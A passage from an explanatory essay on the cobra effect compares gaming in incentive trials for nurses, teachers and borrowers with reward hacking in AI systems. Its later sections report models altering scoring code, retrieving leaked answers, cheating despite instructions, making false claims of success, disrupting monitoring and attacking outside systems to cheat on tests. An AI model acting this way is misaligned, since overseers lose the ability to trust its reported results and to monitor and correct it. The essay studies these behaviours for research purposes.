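From May to October 2006, 59% of the monitored single nurses were at work on Mondays, compared with 30% of the others. From November 2006 to June 2007, the figure was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, it was about 25% for the monitored nurses and 35% for the others. The size of the early effect is uncertain, because the estimate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points and nobody visited the comparison posts until September. But attendance followed a similar course among the second nurses, falling on monitored days from over 60% in May 2006 to about 30% in July 2007, when it was no better than in the comparison posts.

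The recorded absences did not show this decline. In February 2006 the second nurses had unexcused absences on almost 20% of monitored days, and this share did not rise as fewer of them came to work. Instead, the share of "exempt" days rose from about 17%, and the share of days with a broken machine rose from about 3%.

Exempt days, when a nurse had other official duties such as a meeting or a vaccination campaign, counted as days at work. In a month with four Mondays, a nurse with no exemptions had to come in on two of them to avoid a fine. With one exemption she had to come in once, and with two she didn't have to come in at all.

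Only officials at the larger health centres that supervised the nurses could grant exemptions, and they were supposed to check each claim. Banerjee and colleagues found that exemptions had increased for fieldwork such as "surveys", which nobody could verify, while official meetings had not become more frequent. The supervisors either handed out these excuses or let nurses invent them, and would not share their own lists of exempt days with the researchers.

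The district had written exemptions into the rules, so it had not simply overlooked them as a cause. But its head and Seva Mandir seem to have assumed that supervisors would refuse false claims. The supervisors had little reason to refuse them, since they had to deal with the nurses' complaints. If the designers assumed that exemptions would stay near their initial level, the early increase was a cobra effect. But Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs of the increase and he did not stop it, so from then on the health administration was knowingly tolerating the gaming of its scheme.

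The broken machines come closer to the strict definition. A nurse whose machine failed did not have to stamp until she had a working one, and she could delay the replacement by not being there when the monitor came. Some machines looked as if somebody had thrown them at a wall. The designers had locked and password-protected the machines against false stamps, but they had apparently treated breakdowns as accidents. In September 2007 they required nurses to bring broken machines to a nearby office and collect them within three days. The nurses told Seva Mandir that they would break the machines. If they said so before the scheme began, the risk was known, which counts against calling this a cobra effect.

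Nurses' attendance was itself a proxy for health care. When the fines brought more nurses to work, the number of patients hardly changed, and an open post typically had fewer than one patient at a time. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that people had given up on the public system or needed more time to notice that it had improved.

Seva Mandir had already achieved much better results with teachers. It ran about 150 small schools in the same district, each with one teacher, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2012) compares 57 schools that received a camera by lottery with 56 that did not. In the camera schools, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and both showed at least eight children.

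Teachers with cameras earned 500 rupees a month if they worked 10 days or fewer, plus 50 for each further day, to a maximum of about 1,300. Teachers without cameras earned a flat 1,000, which a teacher with a camera could match by working 20 days.

Over 30 months of unannounced visits, the absence rate was 21% in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Teachers were responding at least partly to the money. Those who had missed too many days to earn a bonus that month became more likely to come in when the next month began. Teachers already earning the bonus showed no such increase.

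Duflo and colleagues also checked for cheating directly by comparing the photographs with the results of surprise visits on 1,337 school days. On 88 of those days, or 7%, the photographs were valid but the visitor had found the school closed. On 54 of the 88, the teacher had been there for both photographs but left in between. On most of the others, the visit took place after school hours or times were missing. The photographs couldn't show whether a teacher stayed between them, but few teachers took advantage of this.

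Teachers with cameras attended more often, and when their schools were open they were as likely to be teaching as the other teachers. About as many pupils came on each open day, so the additional days gave each child about 30% more days of instruction. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests that had no effect on their teachers' pay, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. By February 2006, 26% of them had moved to government schools, which required them to show that they were ready, compared with 16% of pupils elsewhere.

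One organization ran both schemes in one district, so the difference in their rules may explain the difference in results. Seva Mandir paid the teachers itself, and checking whether a photograph met the conditions required no judgment. With the nurses, it could only pass its records to officials, who decided what to do with them. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary by the research network behind the evaluation, concludes that such schemes fail quickly if supervisors have "any discretion". That is too strong a conclusion to draw from one trial, especially one in which the supervisors also had a reason to use their discretion against the scheme.

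Nobody randomly assigned the two designs, either. The nurses worked for the government and could only lose money, while the teachers were on short contracts and could earn more than before. The camera scheme also had a similar loophole, because a teacher who reported a broken camera received credit for the missed day. Duflo and colleagues report no tampering with the cameras, so closing loopholes can't be the whole explanation.

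### Paying for test scores

A surprise visit can show whether a teacher is at school, but measuring what pupils have learned usually requires an exam. Teachers can raise exam scores without teaching more, as some did in Chicago.

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied a prize scheme in 100 primary schools in western Kenya. In 1998 and 1999, a Dutch organization called International Child Support let 50 randomly chosen schools compete for prizes such as suits and tea sets, worth 21 to 43% of a teacher's monthly salary. Prizes went to the schools with the highest average scores in district exams or the largest improvements. A pupil who missed the exam was given 15 out of 100 on most papers, where guessing would earn about 25, and zero on the English paper.

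By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula that decided the prizes. About two-thirds of this came from having more pupils take the exam. The change in the formula is approximately

[(T − 12.9) × Δp + p × ΔT] / σ

where p is the share of pupils who take the exam, T is their average score and σ is the standard deviation of scores. Δ means the change due to the prizes, and 12.9 is the average score assigned to an absent pupil across the seven subjects. With T at 38, persuading one more pupil to sit the exam added about 25 points for that pupil even if the pupil had learned nothing. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, which with a σ of 12.2 added 0.14. Higher scores among those who took the exam added another 0.08.

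International Child Support also gave pupils its own exam, which did not count toward the prizes. In the second year, scores on it were 0.02 standard deviations lower in the prize schools, with a standard error of 0.06. Nearly all the district papers were multiple-choice, while most questions on this exam were fill-in-the-blank. Pupils in the prize schools did better, relative to pupils in the other schools, on its few harder multiple-choice questions than on the fill-in-the-blank ones, perhaps because their teachers had taught them to answer every multiple-choice question.

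Headmasters in the prize schools reported more exam preparation sessions, but teachers were still absent about 20% of the time. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they had set more homework because of the scheme, but pupils' reports showed no difference in homework between the prize schools and the comparison schools.

This was closer to gaming a known target than to a cobra effect. The organizers counted only pupils enrolled at the start, to stop schools from recruiting strong ones, and penalized missed exams, to stop teachers from keeping weak ones away, so they knew that the average depended on who sat the exam. They may not have expected so much of the gain to come from changes in who sat it, since they had hoped to reduce the dropout rate, which didn't change. Many of the schools already offered exam coaching, so that was familiar too.

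Glewwe and colleagues can't rule out that pupils made moderate learning gains, and the difference between the effects on the two exams could be due to chance. After the prizes ended, the advantage on the formula disappeared. The effect on district exam scores fell to about 0.08 standard deviations, but so many pupils had left the sample by then that the data are consistent with pupils having kept all of the earlier gain or none of it.

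In India, a similar reward had broader effects. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports on 300 government primary schools in Andhra Pradesh. A lottery assigned 100 schools to pay each teacher for the progress of that teacher's own pupils, 100 to pay all their teachers for the progress of the whole school, and 100 to pay no bonus. In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees per teacher for each percentage point that average mathematics and language scores rose beyond the first five. A rise of 12 points earned 3,500 rupees, a little under half a typical month's salary.

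The designers had considered how teachers might exploit this. Pupils took the first test before any school had heard of the bonuses, so staff had no reason to keep scores low, which Campbell had heard some American programmes did. After that, each year's final score became the next year's starting point, so a teacher who held it down by a point would lose 500 rupees that year to gain at most 500 later.

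Every pupil's progress affected the average, so teachers had no special reason to concentrate on the few near a pass mark. From the second year, a pupil who missed the final test counted as a five-point drop, the largest drop any pupil could receive, so keeping a weak pupil at home could never raise the bonus. Outside teams gave the tests, checked the pupils' identities and marked the papers centrally.

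After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.27 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. If teachers had taken time from these subjects to teach the rewarded ones, scores in science and social studies should have fallen. Muralidharan and Sundararaman attribute these gains mostly to pupils' better language and mathematics.

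The tests also included questions that asked for familiar knowledge in an unfamiliar way, and pupils in the bonus schools outperformed other pupils by as much on these as on textbook exercises. In five of six comparisons, they gained about equally on multiple-choice and other questions. In second-year language, they gained 4.2 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 2.7 on the rest, a difference that may partly reflect exam technique.

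Glewwe and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of the results, raised the same possibility for the unrewarded subjects. Some of those questions were also multiple-choice, so coaching for one exam could have helped with another. This seems unlikely to explain all the gains, since pupils also did well on other kinds of question, but the trial had not yet shown whether the gains would last. In reply to the Kenyan findings, Muralidharan and Sundararaman pointed out that the effects of almost every school programme fade when it stops. If so, fading would be weak evidence about whether the original learning was real. But Glewwe and colleagues cite other programmes in the same part of Kenya whose gains did persist.

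Incentive pay doesn't always raise scores. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention randomized trials in New York and Tennessee that found no effect on learning. They suspect that their own scheme worked partly because Indian teachers had been doing so little. About a quarter were absent on a given day, and fewer than half were teaching at any moment, so there was less useful work for the bonus to displace.

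### What kept other routes closed

| Trial | Sites with and without the incentive | What earned the reward or avoided a fine | Who checked it | Effect on a measure that earned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single nurses, Udaipur | 33 and 39 | Few unexcused absences | The nurses' supervisors | Monday attendance up 28 points at first, then 3 |
| Teachers with cameras, Udaipur | 57 and 56 | Days with valid photographs | Seva Mandir | Absence down 21 points; test scores up 0.17 SD |
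| Teachers' prizes, Kenya | 50 and 50 | District exam results | Outside monitors, often other teachers | Separate exam down 0.02 SD |
| Teachers' bonuses, Andhra Pradesh | 200 and 100 | Gains in mathematics and language | Outside teams | Science up 0.11 SD; social studies up 0.18 SD |

Teachers in both Kenya and Andhra Pradesh commonly prepared pupils for the exam. In the Indian trial, 64% of teachers in the bonus schools said they had given their classes special preparation, twice the share in the other schools, though they were no more likely to come to work. But the tests in the two trials differed. Only 22 to 43% of the questions on the Indian tests were multiple-choice, so teaching guessing strategies could raise only part of the score. On the other questions, the easiest way to raise scores may have been to teach the subject.

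Glewwe and colleagues suggest that the Indian bonuses may also have worked better because they rewarded individual teachers. The trial partly supports this. After two years, pupils were 0.28 standard deviations ahead where teachers earned their own bonuses and 0.15 ahead where the whole school shared one. But the shared bonus still raised learning in India, so sharing alone can't explain why the Kenyan prizes failed to raise it.

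In the camera schools, the metric was close to the goal. A teacher who had to be in a classroom for five hours with at least eight children had little reason not to teach. The interviewed teachers said they spent hardly any time preparing, so most of the effort of the job was in turning up, which the photographs recorded. Nurses who turned up had few patients to treat, so they may have seen less point in coming.

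People also need time to find a way round a rule, so a short trial can make an incentive look safer than it is. The fines for nurses seemed to work for about six months. In Kenya, the effect on exam participation became clear only in the second year, after a prize ceremony at which some teachers apparently first realized that absent pupils lowered their chances of a prize. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites a study of fish vendors in Chile in which stricter enforcement of a sales ban helped vendors learn how inspectors worked and get better at avoiding them. The effect of the cameras lasted longer, although it shrank. Four years after the scheme began, attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others.

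Researchers who report no gaming can rule out only the kinds they checked for. Even a separate measure of the goal can miss some wasted money. For example, the average test score could still have risen if a few teachers had faked photographs while the rest worked harder.

### Measuring how easily people can change their scores

In the attendance and teaching trials, the designers guessed in advance how people might respond, but the economists Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight measured how people responded. Lenders in Kenya and elsewhere use records of phone use to decide how much to lend, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their loan limits. To imitate this, the economists built an app that recorded phone use and paid rewards, and tested it with 1,557 people.

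Each week, a lottery assigned each participant either no extra payment or a payment for changing one listed behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. The economists judged how hard each behaviour was to change by how much people changed it when paid. They also recorded whether paying for one behaviour changed the others. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and texts were easier to change than calls. Average call length was easier to change than the variation in call length.

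In the model, moving a behaviour d units away from its usual level costs a person ½cd². If the scoring rule gives each unit a weight of β, she gains βd and does best by choosing d = β/c. Her score then rises by β²/c without any change in her income or ability to repay.

Suppose the weight on calls is 4 and two users have costs of 2 and 8. The first makes 2 extra calls and gains 8 points, while the second makes half an extra call, on average, and gains 2. Halving the weight reduces the gains to 2 and 0.5, so the unfair gap between the users falls from 6 points to 1.5. The useful difference between two people whose natural call counts differ by one falls only from 4 points to 2. A smaller weight thus reduces manipulation faster than information. If both users had the same cost, they would gain equally and the ranking would not change, though both would have wasted some effort.

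The robust method chooses all the weights together to minimize the average squared error after people have responded, while an ordinary regression fits the weights to behaviour before anyone had a reason to change it. The economists compare the two in a simulation with three behaviours, which they picked to show how badly the usual methods can fail. In this simulation, the behaviour that best predicts the outcome is also the easiest to change.

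| Scoring rule | Weight on the easiest behaviour | Error if nobody responds | Error after people respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| Regression refitted once after people respond | 0.06 | 3.3 | 626 |
| Regression refitted 1,000 times | 0.49 | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Robust rule with the true costs | 0.50 | 9.2 | 1.94 |
| Robust rule with inaccurate costs | 0.66 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

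Refitting the regression eventually produces almost the same rule as the robust method, but only after the lender has announced a thousand rules and suffered the errors of the early ones. The robust rule fits the old data less well but fits better once people respond. Even with inaccurate costs, it makes far smaller errors than the ordinary regression.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested the method by offering participants up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Telling some participants how the rule worked made the ordinary rules about 23% less accurate on average, but the robust rules only about 8% less accurate. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which the economists have since revised and retitled *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

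The method doesn't require anyone to know how people change a behaviour. If participants found a way to inflate their calls during a paid week, calls would appear easy to change in the data, and the rule would give them less weight. But the method covers only the behaviours that the economists listed and paid people to change. A lender who adds a new behaviour has no estimate of how hard it is to change until somebody runs another experiment.

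An experiment that pays for one behaviour at a time could also miss a trick that becomes worthwhile only under the full rule. A user might never bother to hand her phone to a richer friend for a week just to earn one extra payment for calls. But when a lender rewards a whole pattern of use, that one swap changes all the rewarded behaviours together. The lender leaves out who is holding the phone, assuming it is always the borrower. The model also assumes that costs rise smoothly from zero, whereas handing over a phone has a fixed cost, like the villager's pens.

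A laboratory experiment could study this kind of discovery directly. The experimenters would pay participants for a score, leave one unannounced way to raise it without serving the goal, and vary the payment at random. They could also ask other participants to set the reward and write down beforehand how they expected people to respond. None of these five trials recorded the designers' expectations this systematically, so it is still unclear whether the nurses' broken machines surprised the designers.

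## Evidence from trained AI systems

Researchers can much more easily leave a loophole in a scoring rule and study what happens when the agent is a computer program, because they can give it the same task hundreds of times and record everything it does. Manheim and Garrabrant wrote their classification partly for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers want. They argued that Goodhart effects matter more the harder someone optimizes a metric, and that AI makes it possible to optimize much harder.

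### The designer as regulator

For a trained AI system, the regulator is the designer, such as a company that wants a system to write computer programs. The goal is programs that work, and the metric is the number of automatic tests they pass. An ignored cause is any feature of the training or test environment that affects the score but that the designer left out or assumed would stay the same, such as a copy of the answers on the machine.

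In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task many times, a scoring program rates each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score works much like a bounty, though its effect is perhaps more direct, because a villager can ignore a bounty, whereas training changes the system's behaviour itself.

The analogy fits less closely when it comes to motives. The villager breeds cobras because he has worked out that it pays, but a system in training doesn't have to work anything out. Suppose 1 villager in 100 breeds cobras out of habit and brings in three times as many carcasses as a hunter. Nobody compares the two methods, but each year a new generation replaces the old one and copies each elder in proportion to the carcasses that elder brought in. The ratio of breeders to hunters triples every year, so after five years 71% of the village breeds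 cobras. Reinforcement learning can spread an exploit in much the same way, as long as the system stumbles on it once or twice.

The agent's old goal, Gₐ₀, is also hard to identify, because nobody knows what goal a half-trained system has, if any. This makes it hard to say what the system gives up by cheating.

Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. The term applies regardless of what the designer knew, so it covers both cobra effects and gaming a known target.

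### From a robot hand to language models

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a simulated robot hand that researchers trained in 2017 to grasp a ball, using human judgments of its attempts. The hand learned to hover in front of the ball so that it only appeared to be holding it. The designers had in effect assumed that if the hand looked as if it was holding the ball, it was, and so ignored another cause of that appearance, the hand's position relative to the camera.

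Five years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when someone pushes too hard on an imperfect score. Companies often train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to satisfy a *reward model*, a second system that predicts which answers people will prefer. Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for the people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized answers for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score, which played the part of the goal, rose at first and then fell. When they simply generated n answers and picked the best, it followed

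R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain in the large model's score, d is how far the picking has moved the answers away from the system's usual ones, and α and β depend on the smaller reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The goal then peaks when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking from more than that raises the smaller model's score but makes the chosen answer worse.

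Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to answers unlike those the smaller model had learned from. They did not expect adversarial effects, in which a system actively manipulates the score, because their models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies". This seems right for deliberate manipulation, but the robot hand needed no strategy to raise its score. Their systems also had few causes to exploit, since they could only write answers and could not alter the scoring program.

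Later systems can run commands, edit files and sometimes use the internet. They also write out reasoning, some of it about their own training. OpenAI reports in *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* that one model in training sometimes considered how its actions might affect the behaviour of future models.

Rogero describes a more serious case from 2026. Models that OpenAI was training exploited an internal software system for over two months, and the company noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Days later the models found another way to use the same system and went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tests. They were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been working on.

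### How often systems cheat

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, gives some of the earliest rates of cheating by large language models. An early version of OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks. On one of the research tasks, it eventually cheated in every run. Across its tests, METR saw recent models alter the scoring code or get hold of the scorer's answers. On the research tasks, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which may have made cheating easier and suggested the idea. But those tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for them, so the comparison doesn't isolate one reason for the higher rate.

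METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It gave o3 one task 20 times under each of five instructions and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

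With so few runs, chance could explain all the differences between these rows. The cheating doesn't seem to come from ignorance of what the designer wanted. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans followed the user's intention, o3 answered no 10 times out of 10. An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that o3 used that knowledge when it made the plan, but the case still differs greatly from that of the robot hand.

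METR's tests differ from a bounty because o3 received no reward for scoring well on them. The incentive came earlier, when OpenAI trained the model, and METR was probably observing a habit formed then. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model tested searched for leaked answers even when no leak was possible, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui describes this as a shortcut learned in training environments that did leak answers. This explanation is plausible, but Gui tested finished models and didn't observe their training.

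*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that had both an honest solution and a shortcut, such as finding particular records in a large log. Their rates of cheating ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's design and initial training, cheated only 0.6% of the time. After that initial training, R1-Zero learned by reinforcement and V3 mostly from examples, so reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate to explain the difference. However, Thaman acknowledges that their later training differed in other ways too.

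Thaman's most useful comparison makes honest work harder while keeping the same shortcuts available. A typical honest solution took 12 steps on the standard tasks and 23 on the harder ones. The cheating rate rose in all 13 models, and the average across models doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%. The villager in the worked example likewise switched to breeding cobras once wild ones became scarce. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never cheated on the standard tasks, cheated on 1.8% of the harder ones, though a rise that small could be due to chance.

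Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% when Thaman closed off the shortcuts by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring program and checking intermediate steps. The models completed about 83% of tasks either way, so most of them evidently did not need the shortcuts. Thaman's detection rules cover only exploits that someone had thought of, so the true rates may be higher. All 13 models are also at least a year old.

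Rogero collects newer figures, some of them much higher. In early 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June, the software company Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a public coding benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce judged that nearly 2% of real users' coding sessions contained severe misconduct, such as false claims of success or attempts to weaken monitoring.

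These figures come from different tasks and measure different things, so they can't show whether cheating is becoming more common. Findings are also mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. Two studies Rogero cites found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

The most recent reports are more encouraging. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a tracker that compares models on reward hacking, according to the German news item *Reward-Hacking* (2026). *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays a finding that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR warned in 2025 that a fall in obvious cheating would need careful checking. If a company penalizes a system whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the system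 may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The monitor's verdict has then become a new metric, which can also be improved through causes the company left out. METR suggests using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them, rather than punishing the system.

### What training adds

Comparing finished models can't show where the cheating came from. *Countdown-Code* (2026) follows the same models through training in an environment that allowed cheating, then tests them on a separate set of programming problems. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of apparently successful solutions that looked like cheating rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after learning from examples and reached 17% after reinforcement learning. Because these problems were new to the models, they had learned something more general than one trick.

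Anthropic reported a wider effect in November 2025. According to Rogero, models that learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. It worked better to tell the models during training that cheating was acceptable, so that they were following instructions when they cheated. Why this works is still poorly understood. There is no comparable evidence in the records of animal bounties, which don't cover whether people who faked their claims also became less honest in other parts of their lives.

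The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes training a system on real programming problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier research had shown that such training environments can accidentally include the fix that programmers later wrote. In later stages of training, the system began using many new ways to reach these fixes. The team couldn't cut off the internet, because the system needed it for legitimate work, so it blocked suspicious requests and told the system why. When team members read the system's subsequent attempts, they found that the cheating had effectively stopped. They could only look for kinds of cheating they would recognize, but they could still check more than a bounty office, which has never been able to review everything a villager did.

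### Ignored causes and known targets

A well-documented example of an ignored cause in a trained system is ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. Its use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which the company had trained with a reward for playful language. Answers in this style made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as the rest.

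OpenAI then compared pairs of answers to the same problem, and in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the system's own answers as training material. In March 2026 the company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, so it had the same habit.

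The goal was a playful style, the metric was the reward, and the cause left out was the number of creatures. OpenAI writes that it rewarded them "unknowingly". Historians of snake bounties would find a similar statement of what the regulator believed useful. The case is an imperfect example of the cobra effect because nothing suggests that the system had aims of its own or tried to exploit the reward.

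Few of the other cases come with such a statement, so classifying them takes some guesswork.

| Case | What raised the score | What the designer knew | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand | Position relative to the camera | Apparently took a visible grasp for a real one | Ignored cause |
| ChatGPT's goblins | Creature words | Rewarded them unknowingly | Ignored cause |
| Qwen's system, first leaks | Fixes left in the environment | Earlier research had reported such leaks | Known target |
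| Qwen's system, later exploits | New routes to the same fixes | Apparently found them during training | Ignored cause at first |
| o3 in METR's tests | Access to answers or scoring code | METR had tried to prevent cheating but missed some loopholes | Unclear |
| Thaman's benchmark | Shortcuts of several listed kinds | Expected them and set up detection | Known target |

The later Qwen exploits could go in either group, depending on how broadly the cause is described. The team already knew that a system could raise its score by finding the published fix, but it seems not to have foreseen every route to it. Treating each route as a separate cause is more useful here, because the team had to discover each one before it could block it.

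*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) deliberately plants loopholes so that a program can automatically detect when a system uses one. This makes the measured rates of gaming more reliable, but they cover only loopholes the designers already knew about. A cobra effect has to surprise the person who set the metric, so using a planted loophole doesn't count as one.

### Causal influence diagrams

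A designer would rather find an ignored cause before training than after. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) look for problems using a *causal influence diagram*. This is an arrow diagram like the one for the cobra effect, but with one node marked as the agent's decision, D, and at least one as its utility, U, which the agent maximizes.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if it can get more utility by influencing X. They prove that a causal diagram allows this if and only if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision D through X to its utility U.

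The main example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The three nodes are the post it shows (D), the user's opinions (O) and the clicks (U). The post affects the clicks both directly (D → U) and through the user's opinions (D → O → U), so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions.

Suppose the chances of a click are as follows, and that a moderate post leaves opinions as they were.

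| Post | If the post can change opinions | If opinions stay as they were |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 30% | 30% |
| Polarizing | 55% | 25% |

The system earns more by showing the polarizing post, but only because that post changes the user's opinions. Without this effect, the polarizing post would get fewer clicks than the moderate one. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. This removes the arrow from O to the reward, so the polarizing post is worth 25% again and the system shows the moderate one.

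The method works only if someone has included users' opinions (O) in the diagram. Designers who had never thought about opinions would draw a single arrow from posts to clicks. They would see click rates of 55% for one post and 30% for the other, and might conclude that users simply like polarizing posts. The official's diagram for the bounty similarly omits captive cobras, so the criterion would flag only the killing of wild cobras, which is what he wants. It would flag captive cobras if he added them, but he would need to have thought of breeding to do so.

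Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) acknowledged this limit in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, which presents an earlier version of the method. They write that the diagram must be known, that it can overstate incentives, and that the analysis assumes a perfectly rational agent. They also mention that someone made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code just by choosing the right moves. A system learning to play the game could in principle rewrite its own score this way, and few people drawing a diagram of the game would include that possibility. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) apply the diagrams to this kind of tampering and describe designs that remove the incentive for it.

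They have two partial answers to the problem of incomplete diagrams. AI designers choose many of the arrows themselves, so they should understand those arrows better than an official understands a village. The analysis is also simple enough to repeat for several possible diagrams. These answers help when a designer is unsure about an arrow, but not much when a node is missing from every diagram.

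A broad node can sometimes cover causes that nobody has listed. The 2019 paper describes a system that answers questions about the future and earns a reward for being right. If it predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may panic and make the prediction come true. The designers can't list every way an answer might change events, but they can put all of them into one node, the state of the world. They can then toss a coin for each question, as the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads it, and the system is later rewarded or penalized according to what happened.

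The system can therefore affect the world through its answer only when it has nothing to gain by doing so. This protects against ways of influencing events that nobody has imagined, as long as people leave the answer unread whenever the system could gain, and the system can't affect the world in another way. A bounty office can't use this method because it has to receive a carcass to pay for it.

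### Comparing systems with people

Researchers could not collect some of this evidence from people. METR could give o3 the same task 20 times, changing only the instruction. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* includes full records of 2,225 attempts in 89 environments. Nobody had counted the rats in Hanoi, but Gao and colleagues could measure the goal itself because they had defined it.

Thaman could read the model's written reasoning in some cheating episodes, and 72% of these contained an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Thaman warns that such reasoning may leave out what drove the behaviour. Interviews with teachers and nurses have the same weakness, and they usually take place long after the event.

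Even 1,000 runs of o3 are in some ways a small sample. All copies of the model share the same training, so the runs are more like watching one villager 1,000 times than watching 1,000 villagers. If a model cheats in 30% of runs, we therefore can't infer what share of people would cheat under the same incentive.

METR's comparison with people suggests the difference can be large. METR paid people to attempt its tasks and offered them more for higher scores, yet it knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. People also had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. They may also have worried about losing the work or their reputation. Those concerns are part of the old goal in Manheim and Garrabrant's equation, and a designer can't assume a trained system has them.

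The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to people than its size. Thaman found more cheating when honest work became harder and less when the shortcuts were closed, and both results follow from the comparison the villager made between the effort of honest work and that of a shortcut. A government could also have AI systems look for loopholes in a draft bounty scheme before announcing it. They might well suggest breeding cobras, or something no official had considered. But in a simulated village, the systems could obtain carcasses only in ways the programmers had included or through bugs in the simulation.
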